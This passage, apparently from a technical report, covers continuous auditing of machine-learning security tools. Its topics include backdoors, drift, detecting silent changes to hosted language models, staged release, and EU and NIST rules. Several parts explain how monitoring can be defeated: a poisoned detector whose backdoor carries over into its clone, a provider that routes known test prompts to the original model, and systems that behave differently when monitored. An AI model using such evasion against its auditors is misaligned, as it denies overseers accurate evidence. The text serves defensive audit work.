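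Knowing which features changed can help an analyst find the cause. CADE identifies the features that contribute most to an item's distance from the nearest class. For one sample from FakeDoc, an Android malware family absent from the training data, it selected 42 features out of more than 1,000. Many concerned sending or reading text messages, which matched published reports that FakeDoc signs victims up to paid services by text. The analyst still needed those reports to know what the features meant, since a legitimate messaging app would use many of the same functions.

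To identify an attack, the team needs evidence from outside the monitor, such as a sandbox log, a record of recent software updates or the source of the unusual files. It should look for that evidence before retraining on the new data, because an attacker who caused the alarm may also have supplied the data.

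## Reference copies, repeated tests and rollback

When a monitor raises an alarm, either the traffic or the defence itself may have changed. A team can tell which by keeping a second copy of the defence and giving both copies the same items. If their verdicts differ, the traffic cannot be the reason.

### Comparing a deployed system with its clone

Taddeo and colleagues want organisations to control security systems instead of trusting them. They propose that suppliers keep a clone of each deployed system, which is the same system running in controlled conditions, not a simulation. The supplier regularly runs simulated attacks against the clone to establish a baseline and compares the deployed system with that baseline 24 hours a day. If the two diverge beyond a threshold, the supplier receives an alert.

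The proposal does not specify whether the clone and the deployed system should receive the same items. If the clone received only simulated attacks and the deployed system received only live traffic, they would behave differently for that reason alone. A fair comparison requires giving both the same items and counting how often their verdicts differ.

Copying a system also copies any backdoor already in it. Suppose an attacker poisons a detector's training data in January and the supplier clones the detector in February. Both versions will pass every file that contains the trigger, so their outputs will match and comparing them won't reveal the attacks. Simulated attacks would reveal the backdoor only if one of them contained the trigger. Taddeo and colleagues also recommend in-house development, which could keep a backdoor out, but if it fails to, the clone adds no protection against that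 backdoor.

A frozen clone also diverges from a system that is learning properly. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) tested malware detectors that update themselves after each false alarm. One update method reduced the false-alarm rate on hard-to-classify harmless files from 37.9% to 26.5%. A frozen clone would have disagreed with the updated detector on at least 11% of those files, mostly because the updated detector had improved.

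The supplier could let the clone learn too, but if the two copies learn from different data, they will diverge even without an attack. If two anomaly detectors each calculate an average from 1,000 data points with a standard deviation of σ, the averages will typically differ by about σ√(2/1,000), or 4.5% of σ. Training both copies on the same live data removes this difference, but then anyone who poisons that data poisons both copies.

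### What a clone can catch

A frozen clone can still reveal changes that affect only the deployed system, such as an intruder lowering a detector's sensitivity, an analyst writing too broad an exception, a false note in an assistant's memory, or an update that installed incorrectly. It can also reveal poisoning through live data if the clone was made before the poisoning.

For files that should never change, checking a digital signature takes less work than comparing them with a clone. But a signature cannot show whether an authorised change, such as a new exception, lets an attack through. A team could test the clone and the deployed system on 1,000 known attacks each night and investigate any that only the clone catches. This also works for a system that learns, because the test does not flag improvements. The clone lets the team run such tests without putting malware on working machines.

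### Why a 0% threshold fails

Taddeo and colleagues warn that monitoring could become unworkable if the threshold for divergence is too sensitive. They suggest that a 0% threshold may still be practical for systems developed in house and trained against simulated attacks, because small divergences should then be rare. Even with these precautions, a system that keeps learning can change, and a randomised system can give different answers to the same input.

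A language model can give different results for the same input even when nobody has changed the model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks. They recorded log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens (words or parts of words). The values fluctuated around an average. One cause is that a server processes several requests together, and the other requests can slightly affect the result. Successive requests may also go to different processors. A company that runs its own model can have the same problems.

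If two copies of an unchanged model disagree by chance on one item in 10,000, a 0% threshold will produce 1,000 alerts a day on a stream of 10 million daily events. The team should measure how often the copies disagree before setting the threshold. If they disagree on 0.1% of items, a test with 10,000 items will produce about 10 disagreements. Fewer than one test in 500 will produce more than 20 by chance, so a threshold of 0.2% would be reasonable. A 0% threshold suits a frozen decision tree, which always gives the same score to the same features.

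### Testing every new version

A fixed test set makes versions easy to compare, because any difference in results comes from the versions, not the test items. But its attacks become outdated, and developers gradually choose versions that happen to suit it. Suppose a team tests 20 candidate versions on the same 1,000 malicious files, and each has a true miss rate of 10%. If their errors are independent, the candidate with the best score will appear to miss only about 8%.

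An auditor can reduce this problem by keeping a second test set secret and regularly replacing the items in it. Developers should see only whether a version passes, since detailed results would help them tune the next version to the test. Scores from before and after a replacement are not directly comparable, so the auditor should run both the old and the new version on each refreshed set.

An update that improves average accuracy can still cause negative flips, where only the old version was right, and many of these may come from one malware family. In this invented example, a team tests two versions on 10,000 files:

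| Files | Number | Old version correct | New version correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 5,000 | 4,900 | 4,950 |
| Malware family A | 3,000 | 2,700 | 2,850 |
| Malware family B | 1,900 | 1,710 | 1,805 |
| Malware family C | 100 | 95 | 10 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,405 | 9,615 |

Accuracy rises from 94% to 96%, the false-alarm rate halves, and the overall miss rate falls from 9.9% to 6.7%. But detection of family C falls from 95% to 10%, so an attacker who uses that family can now get most of their files through.

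*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the fraction of test items that are negative flips. In the example, at least 85 of the 5,000 malicious files are negative flips, a rate of at least 1.7%. Even this rate could look acceptable, so the team should also count the flips in each family.

In a small family, a few lost detections may be due to chance. If two versions are equally good at detecting a family, each file on which they disagree is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, so five disagreements would all be losses about 3% of the time. With 100 families and five disagreements in each, about three families would show only losses by chance. An analyst should therefore examine the files before blocking the release.

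A low negative flip rate is not enough to approve a version either, since a detector that catches little has little to lose. Ghiani and colleagues tested three ways of updating a neural network that detects Android malware:

| Update method | Negative flips among malware | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | 7.1% | 76% |
| New data, with a penalty for losing correct verdicts | 3.4% | 64% |
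| All old and new data | 2.9% | 85% |

The penalty made this detector miss much more malware. Training on all the data gave the best result on both measures. Large security companies may be unable to do this at every update, because their archives can grow to billions of files.

An update can also make a detector easier to evade. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes cases in which the new version still classifies an item correctly but misclassifies altered copies of it that the old version caught. Testers have to repeat the search for such copies against the new version, because replaying the ones that evaded the old version will not reliably find this weakness.

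Before release, the team can also run the new version beside the live one, as Bursztein recommends for retrained filters, and record its verdicts without acting on them. If the two versions' verdicts differ on 0.05% of 10 million daily events, there will be 5,000 differences a day. Analysts could inspect a sample, beginning with items that the old version blocks and the new one would pass. This comparison is a good way to estimate the change in false alarms, but it doesn't show which attacks both versions miss or how attackers will respond once the new version is in service.

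### Detecting a silent change in a hosted model

When a supplier hosts the model, the customer usually cannot copy it or inspect its files, so they can only send the same prompts at different times and compare the answers.

An early attempt to measure such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), became well known for a test that asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. Critics objected that the original test contained only prime numbers. A model that could not recognise a prime would therefore score 100% if it always answered "yes" and 0% if it always answered "no". This made a sharp fall in the score weak evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics, but it was still evidence of changed behaviour, which could break a security tool that relied on the old answers. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study compared versions that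 OpenAI had openly labelled as different, so the change was not silent.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, replaced scores with a statistical comparison of the answers themselves. The user sends about 25 prompts, ten times each, and compares the answers with a reference sample. This sample can come from the same service at an earlier date or from a trusted copy of the model. The test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, then calculates

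average match within the old sample + average match within the new sample − 2 × average match between them.

Suppose two old answers match at 30 of 50 positions on average, two new answers also match at 30, but an old and a new answer match at only 24. The result is 30 + 30 − (2 × 24) = 12, whereas it would be close to 0 if the model had not changed. The user then repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two samples and recalculates the result to see how often chance alone produces a value of 12 or more.

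With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a modified model. The modifications included watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text, and quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save money. The test was much weaker at detecting the mildest form of quantization. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses where customers send requests, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published models. Each audit cost less than $1. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers that passed every test.

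The same test did worse in a later paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), where it detected quantization of some smaller models less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5% of the time. The lower figure is no better than chance, because the false-alarm rate was set at 5%. Gao and colleagues' median covers several models and modifications, so it can hide weak results like these. Cai and colleagues also trained text classifiers to distinguish quantized models from the originals, but these were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself usually revealed its family, but not its size or whether it was quantized.

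*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes another statistical test for whether a model has been quantized, fine-tuned (trained further) or completely replaced. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to three unofficial resellers of language models. One reseller's GPT-5 answered differently from the official model on two benchmarks. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the answers sampled.

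### Cheaper tests for continuous use

Log probabilities contain much more information than text. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x", requested one token in reply, and compared the average log probabilities from two periods. They tested this method on 290 modified versions of five models and compared it with Model Equality Testing and a set of 100 algebra questions.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method for detecting model changes in services that return only text. It looks for prompts where two tokens tie as the most likely first token of the response. With the model's deliberate randomness set to its minimum, most prompts always get the same first token, but these prompts get sometimes one of the tied tokens and sometimes the other. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, after which only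 one of the two appears.

The table compares the methods by AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher change score than an unchanged one. Guessing would give 0.5. Costs are for a year of hourly sampling at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Requests per hour | AUC | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions | 100 | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | 1 | 0.92 | $0.14 |
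| B3IT | 15 | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The B3IT result comes from a later experiment with more models and a wider range of changes, so small differences between it and the other rows mean little. The first three methods also combine ten rounds of requests into each test. Model Equality Testing does worse here than in the original study partly because many of the changes were tiny, some only a single step of further training.

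B3IT sends each of five prompts three times. If an unchanged model outputs one of two tokens at random, it has a one in four chance of giving the same token all three times. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about one in 1,000, so hourly tests would produce almost nine false alarms a year. When Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues monitored real services, they therefore counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

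They tested 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. A public changelog confirmed one of them, showing that on 29 January 2026 Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The log-probability study had earlier found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints over more than four months but could not confirm them. When the researchers asked four providers about other suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

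Both methods have limits. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. B3IT found usable prompts on 78% of the 131 endpoints tested. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the original model, as Cai and colleagues warn. Customers can make this harder by keeping their prompts secret and similar to ordinary requests.

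Changes that affect only some requests are especially hard to detect. If a provider sends a share s of requests to a different model, the difference measured in Model Equality Testing is s² times what it would be if every request went to that model. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks. At that share, the measured difference would be less than 3% of its full size.

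None of these tests shows whether a change matters for security. The ones that take few resources to run are most useful as a trigger. When one raises an alarm, the team should run its known attacks and harmless items through the model again and look for attacks the model no longer detects.

### Pinned versions and useful logs

Pinning means requesting a specific version of a model instead of the latest one. It prevents many unexpected changes, but the customer still depends on the supplier to honour the request. For example, the request that Together AI redirected contained an exact version number. Suppliers also retire old versions, so a team should test the replacement while the old version is still available.

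Logs let a team repair some of the damage after a bad update. For each verdict, the defence should record a fingerprint of the item and the versions of the model, prompt, rules and threshold that produced it. If the team discovers after a week that a new version misses family C, it can find the files this version passed and scan them again. The team should store the logs where neither an intruder nor the defence itself can alter them. For a hosted model, the team should also save the supplier's stated version and the results of change tests, since the stated version may be wrong.

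### Staged release, rollback and urgent updates

In a staged release, a supplier limits the damage a faulty update can do by sending it to a small share of machines before the rest. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers without staging it, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. The update required 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20, so this was not a machine-learning fault. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the computers that had already crashed, and staff had to fix many of them by hand.

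A staged release can quickly reveal crashes and excessive false alarms, but it is poor at revealing missed attacks. Suppose the machines running a detector produce 10,000 false alarms and face 100 attacks a day. If the supplier updates 1% of them, that group would normally have about 100 false alarms and one attack a day. A rise to 200 false alarms would be obvious. But if the new version missed 20% of attacks instead of 5%, the supplier would wait almost a week on average for one extra miss, and might not notice it. The supplier therefore has to test the new version against known attacks before releasing it.

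Delaying an update also leaves machines exposed. Suppose a supplier protects a million machines, and one update in 1,000 crashes every machine that receives it. Sending an update to all machines at once would cause 1,000 crashes on average. If a new attack would infect 200 unprotected machines a day, testing the update on 1% of machines for a day first would allow about 200 infections and avoid about 990 crashes. The delay is worthwhile unless an infection is more than about five times as harmful as a crash.

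If the attack would infect 5,000 machines a day, a full day's delay would be much harder to justify. But a one-hour trial would allow only about 200 infections and still catch a fault that crashes machines immediately. The supplier could also use a signature to block known copies of the malware while it tests a retrained model. Even the signature should go through a short trial, since CrowdStrike's faulty update was also small and rapid.

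Rollback means returning to an earlier version when an update fails. The supplier needs to keep the old model together with its rules, thresholds and feature-extraction software, because an old model may not work correctly with new features. The supplier should also practise rollback and make sure a crashed machine can still restore the old version.

Returning to an old version brings back its weaknesses. In the earlier example, rolling back would restore detection of family C but lose 245 detections in families A and B. If the team can handle the extra false alarms, it could instead keep the new version and temporarily run the old one beside it, blocking files that either version flags. If a detector has been poisoned, the team has to restore a version from before the poisoning. A customer whose supplier has retired the old model cannot roll back, so it needs another tested defence ready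 to take over.

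## Standards and laws on continuous audit

A team that tests its own defence also decides which results count as a failure. Standards bodies and lawmakers have begun to set rules for that decision, though few apply directly to security tools.

In these rules, "continuous" rarely means constant. *EMERALD* (2025), on cloud service certification, uses the word for automatic monitoring, in which software collects data often enough to be useful, compares it with a reference and reports deviations. The company then starts to fix any problem and tells the certifying body about major ones. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, adds that continuous evaluation doesn't require rerunning every test all the time. The framework combines calendar-based reviews, monitoring, scheduled challenges and reassessment after particular events.

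### From a legal requirement to a pass mark

The European standards body ETSI published a procedure for continuous audit in January 2026. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), also known as TS 104 008, starts with four steps:

1. The provider of an AI system gathers the requirements that apply to it, from laws, standards, contracts and its own policies. If they conflict, the law takes precedence.
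2. The provider groups them under qualities such as accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and lists the risks to each.
3. For each risk, the provider writes a requirement that software can check, with a metric, a justified threshold and a frequency.
4. The provider chooses a way to measure the metric and documents the sources of uncertainty.

The result is a machine-readable file, which also configures the software that runs the checks. Interested parties review it before first use and after significant changes. The table shows one of ETSI's two fictional examples beside an invented one for a malware detector.

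| Stage | ETSI's example: an assistant that summarises support tickets | Invented example: a malware detector |
|---|---|---|
| Source | EU data protection law and the AI Act | A customer's contract |
| Quality | Privacy and accountability | Robustness |
| Risk | Personal data appears in summaries or logs | Attackers disguise known malware |
| Requirement | No readable personal data, checked weekly and at each deployment | Disguised malware does not get through, checked nightly and at each release |
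| Metric and threshold | Personal data detected in at most 0.5% of outputs and log entries | Miss rate of at most 5% on disguised samples |
| Measurement | A scan for names, email addresses and phone numbers | Current evasion tools, run against a copy of the detector |

ETSI's fictional assistant passes because a scanner detects personal data in only 0.3% of its outputs. The requirement allows no personal data, but the engineers set the threshold at 0.5% because scanners raise false alarms. Scanners also miss leaks. If this one catches only half of them and all its detections are real, the true rate is 0.6% and the assistant should fail. The sample is also small enough that three detections in 1,000 outputs are consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.9%. ETSI requires providers to identify such uncertainties, including those in testing tools that use AI, but its sample report gives no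 margin of error.

### Evidence, triggers and verdicts

Software collects the evidence automatically. During development, the evidence includes code, settings, data samples and test results. Once the system is in use, it includes logs, the model's weights, inputs and outputs, error rates and records of changes. Providers choose how long to keep the results, and ETSI's examples use 180 and 365 days. A security company may need to keep them longer, because correct labels for malware can take more than two years to arrive.

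A new assessment starts on a schedule, whenever the provider deploys a new model, or after an event such as significant drift, falling performance or a security anomaly. A supplier's silent change to a hosted model would trigger a new assessment only if it caused such an event. For systems with several suppliers, ETSI proposes that the final provider's software query each supplier's assessment results. This helps only if the supplier publishes those results and reassesses the model after changing it, so customers still need their own tests for silent changes.

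The software compares the measurements with the thresholds and writes a report. ETSI offers three ways to judge it:

- In a self-assessment, the provider reviews the report and records whether the system conforms.
- In a third-party assessment, an outside body examines the report and evidence and reaches its own verdict.
- For certification, an accredited body audits the report and issues or revokes a certificate. With constant access to the evidence, it could do this automatically, which ETSI calls a "living certificate".

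When a result misses its threshold, the system loses its conformity status or receives a lower one. The provider then plans a correction, and the next measurements show whether it worked. ETSI does not require the provider to switch the system off or return to an earlier version.

In ETSI's other example, a program that forecasts demand for an online shop has a population stability index of 0.27, above its threshold of 0.20. Its status becomes "non-conformant (temporary)", and the provider has eight days to retrain it on recent data. Retraining a security tool this way could make matters worse if an attacker had caused the drift. The monitor uses the training data as its reference, so after retraining, the monitor would treat the attacker's files as normal.

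### Two trials by the method's developers

In *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems*, Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) tried the method on a system that answers questions about medical images. They trained the system on a collection of radiology images and applied part of a questionnaire on AI in medical devices. They present this as a proof of concept. It illustrates how to turn industry guidelines into checks, but it does not show that the checks catch a failing system.

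An earlier pilot involved two services for exchanging sensitive personal data between banks and regulators. *Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2023) describes how software gathered evidence on a subset of the requirements and sent the results to a certifying body, which issued a certificate. Knoblauch and Großmann concluded that the approach was technically workable.

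Neither trial tested a machine-learning defence under attack. A future trial could let attackers target a detector under continuous audit and measure how long the audit took to reveal that the detector was failing. The results would also be more convincing if outsiders ran the trial. Knoblauch works at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute whose *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* credits the institute with a key role in the ETSI specification.

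### Gaps that NIST found in monitoring

NIST, the US standards institute, has described the problems of monitoring without prescribing a method. For its report AI 800-4, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The workshops had 33, 26 and 157 participants. Rao and colleagues divided monitoring into six categories:

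| Category | Question | Example of a difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Detecting drift without reliable labels |
| Operational | Does it provide consistent service? | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is it transparent and useful to people? | Little knowledge of how users change their behaviour |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Systems that behave differently when monitored |
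| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Complex and changing policies |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Harm spread thinly across many people |

The report lists deceptive behaviour as the only difficulty specific to security. It does not list evasion or poisoning there, perhaps because it concentrates on generative AI and treats incident and flaw reporting as a problem for every category. One participant did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a traditional security vulnerability. The CERT Coordination Center treated the Cylance bypass as a vulnerability in 2019, but no general rule seems to have followed.

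Participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and how to monitor drift when the results quickly lead to changes in the system. They wanted performance baselines and thresholds for corrective action. According to the papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed, labels after deployment are often late, expensive or unavailable, as they are for malware.

Fragmented logs are a practical problem for security teams. If one machine records a triage assistant's verdicts and another records which model version was running, the team may be unable to tell which version produced which verdicts after a bad update.

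AI 800-4 contains no required tests, thresholds or schedule, so there is nothing in it for a company to comply with. It also does not settle how monitoring differs from an audit, and one participant asked whether "continuous" really means continuous.

### The EU AI Act and its gap for security tools

The EU's AI Act contains binding rules on some of these problems, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Three provisions matter most for continuous audit:

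- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model err.
- Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.
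- Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life and to evaluate whether it still complies.

A provider could use Article 43(4) to plan for monthly retraining, with limits on how far error rates may move. The limits matter because a description of the retraining procedure alone would give little information about how the retrained model performs. Article 43(4) does not cover drift in a frozen model, since nobody has modified the system, so monitoring under Article 72 has to detect it.

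These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. ETSI designed its procedure to help providers meet the Act but acknowledges that the Act does not require continuous assessment of this kind.

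Most security tools will probably never be subject to these duties. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure, but Recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A program that monitors water pressure in a supply network could be high-risk, while a malware detector on the same network would not be, even if an attack it missed could shut off the water.

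The exclusion is in a recital, which guides interpretation of the Act but does not bind in the way its articles do. The word "solely" also leaves room for argument about a tool that both detects intruders and shuts down pumps. A security tool could be high-risk for another reason, for example if an employer uses it to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. Even when a system is high-risk because of its role in critical infrastructure, the Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself.

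### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires instead

The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU regulation, covers hardware and software products, including most security tools sold as products. It lists antivirus software among "important" products and puts firewalls and intrusion detection systems in a stricter class that normally requires an outside assessment. A triage service that runs entirely on a supplier's servers may fall outside the regulation.

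Manufacturers must assess cybersecurity risks, test their products' security regularly and fix vulnerabilities without delay. They must also supply security updates, normally for at least five years. When they learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, they have 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. Under the regulation's original timetable, the reporting duties started on 11 September 2026 and most of the others start on 11 December 2027.

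None of these requirements sets a maximum miss rate. A detector could have secure code, timely updates and an excellent reporting process and still let through a third of new malware. Retraining would probably not require a new assessment either, because the regulation's recitals generally exempt security updates that reduce risk without changing a product's purpose.

The regulation defines a vulnerability as any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. That could well include a general bypass like the one Skylight found in Cylance's product. It is less clear whether the definition includes a detector's failure to recognise one new malware family. If it did, antivirus companies might have to send warnings every day.

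### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 takes a slower approach, with annual audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. A security company that uses such a model would benefit only indirectly, because an audit of the developer does not measure how well the company's own prompts, rules and thresholds catch attacks.

A supplier may also retire a hosted model before the next annual audit. If a detector is updated monthly, an annual test of the current version would leave 11 of the year's 12 versions untested. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* makes a similar case against audits every six to twelve months, although the institute has a stake in continuous auditing.

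One advantage of annual audits is that they give people time to ask whether the tests are any good. An automated check will apply a bad threshold every night until someone corrects it. A sensible arrangement would be to run automated checks on every version and have an independent auditor review the tests, thresholds and logs once a year.

### Cost and the choice of measurements

Small firms may be unable to afford continuous audit. ETSI expects an organisation to have experts in both AI and auditing, monitoring infrastructure, a named owner for each system's risks, and AI training for staff. Participants in the NIST workshops also cited cost and the difficulty of hiring qualified people as barriers.

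Staff time is likely to cost more than the simplest tests. An employee who spends two hours on a weekly report for one system will spend 104 hours a year on it. Suppliers could do most of this work once for all their customers. Each customer would still need to test its own exceptions and settings, and a nightly run of known attacks would cover much of that.

A harder problem is that auditors may measure what is easy to measure. Workshop participants raised Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people are under pressure to improve it, and the "streetlight effect", searching only where data is available. Since misses are harder to measure than false alarms, a supplier that has to show steady improvement is likely to concentrate on reducing false alarms, most simply by letting more through.

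ETSI's rules could strengthen this tendency, because a provider can include a standard or policy only if it yields metrics and is suitable for continuous auditing. Knoblauch and Großmann acknowledge that earlier versions of the method gave up some aspects of quality assessment to allow automation. The scheduled challenges in *R-BED* could restore some of what automation leaves out, if they include people trying to defeat the defence. But *R-BED* is a proposal, and its suggested schedules and thresholds are not based on experiments.

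### Independence and secrecy

Under ETSI's procedure, the provider takes the lead in choosing metrics and thresholds, runs the measurements and supplies the evidence. An outside auditor may review these choices but depends on the provider's data. One workshop participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures.

Knoblauch and Großmann warn that a company can alter evidence collected on its own premises. They propose collecting it in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that the company cannot secretly tamper with. ETSI's specification makes the provider responsible for the integrity of the evidence but does not require this protection. Genuine records would still mislead the auditor if the tests were easy, so the auditor also needs a secret test set.

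Secrecy conflicts with ETSI's aim of building trust through openness, but a published list of test attacks would show attackers which methods the defender had not considered. ETSI lets providers mark items as confidential. In both of its examples, the metric and threshold are open but the measurement details are confidential. This is a reasonable compromise for security tools, because customers can see what a pass means without learning how to defeat the test.

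Publishing the conformity status can also help attackers. If the forecasting program in ETSI's example had been a malware detector, attackers could have learned from a public notice on 7 August, with a correction due on 15 August, that they had about a week to exploit the weakness. The provider could tell customers and regulators immediately and delay the public notice until the correction was in place, but an attacker who was also a customer would still get the early warning.

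The stored evidence is also a target because it can include the model's weights, which would help a thief find ways to evade the model. Auditors rarely need their own copy of the weights. They can use a digital fingerprint to identify the version the provider tested, and run secret attacks on a copy the provider controls.
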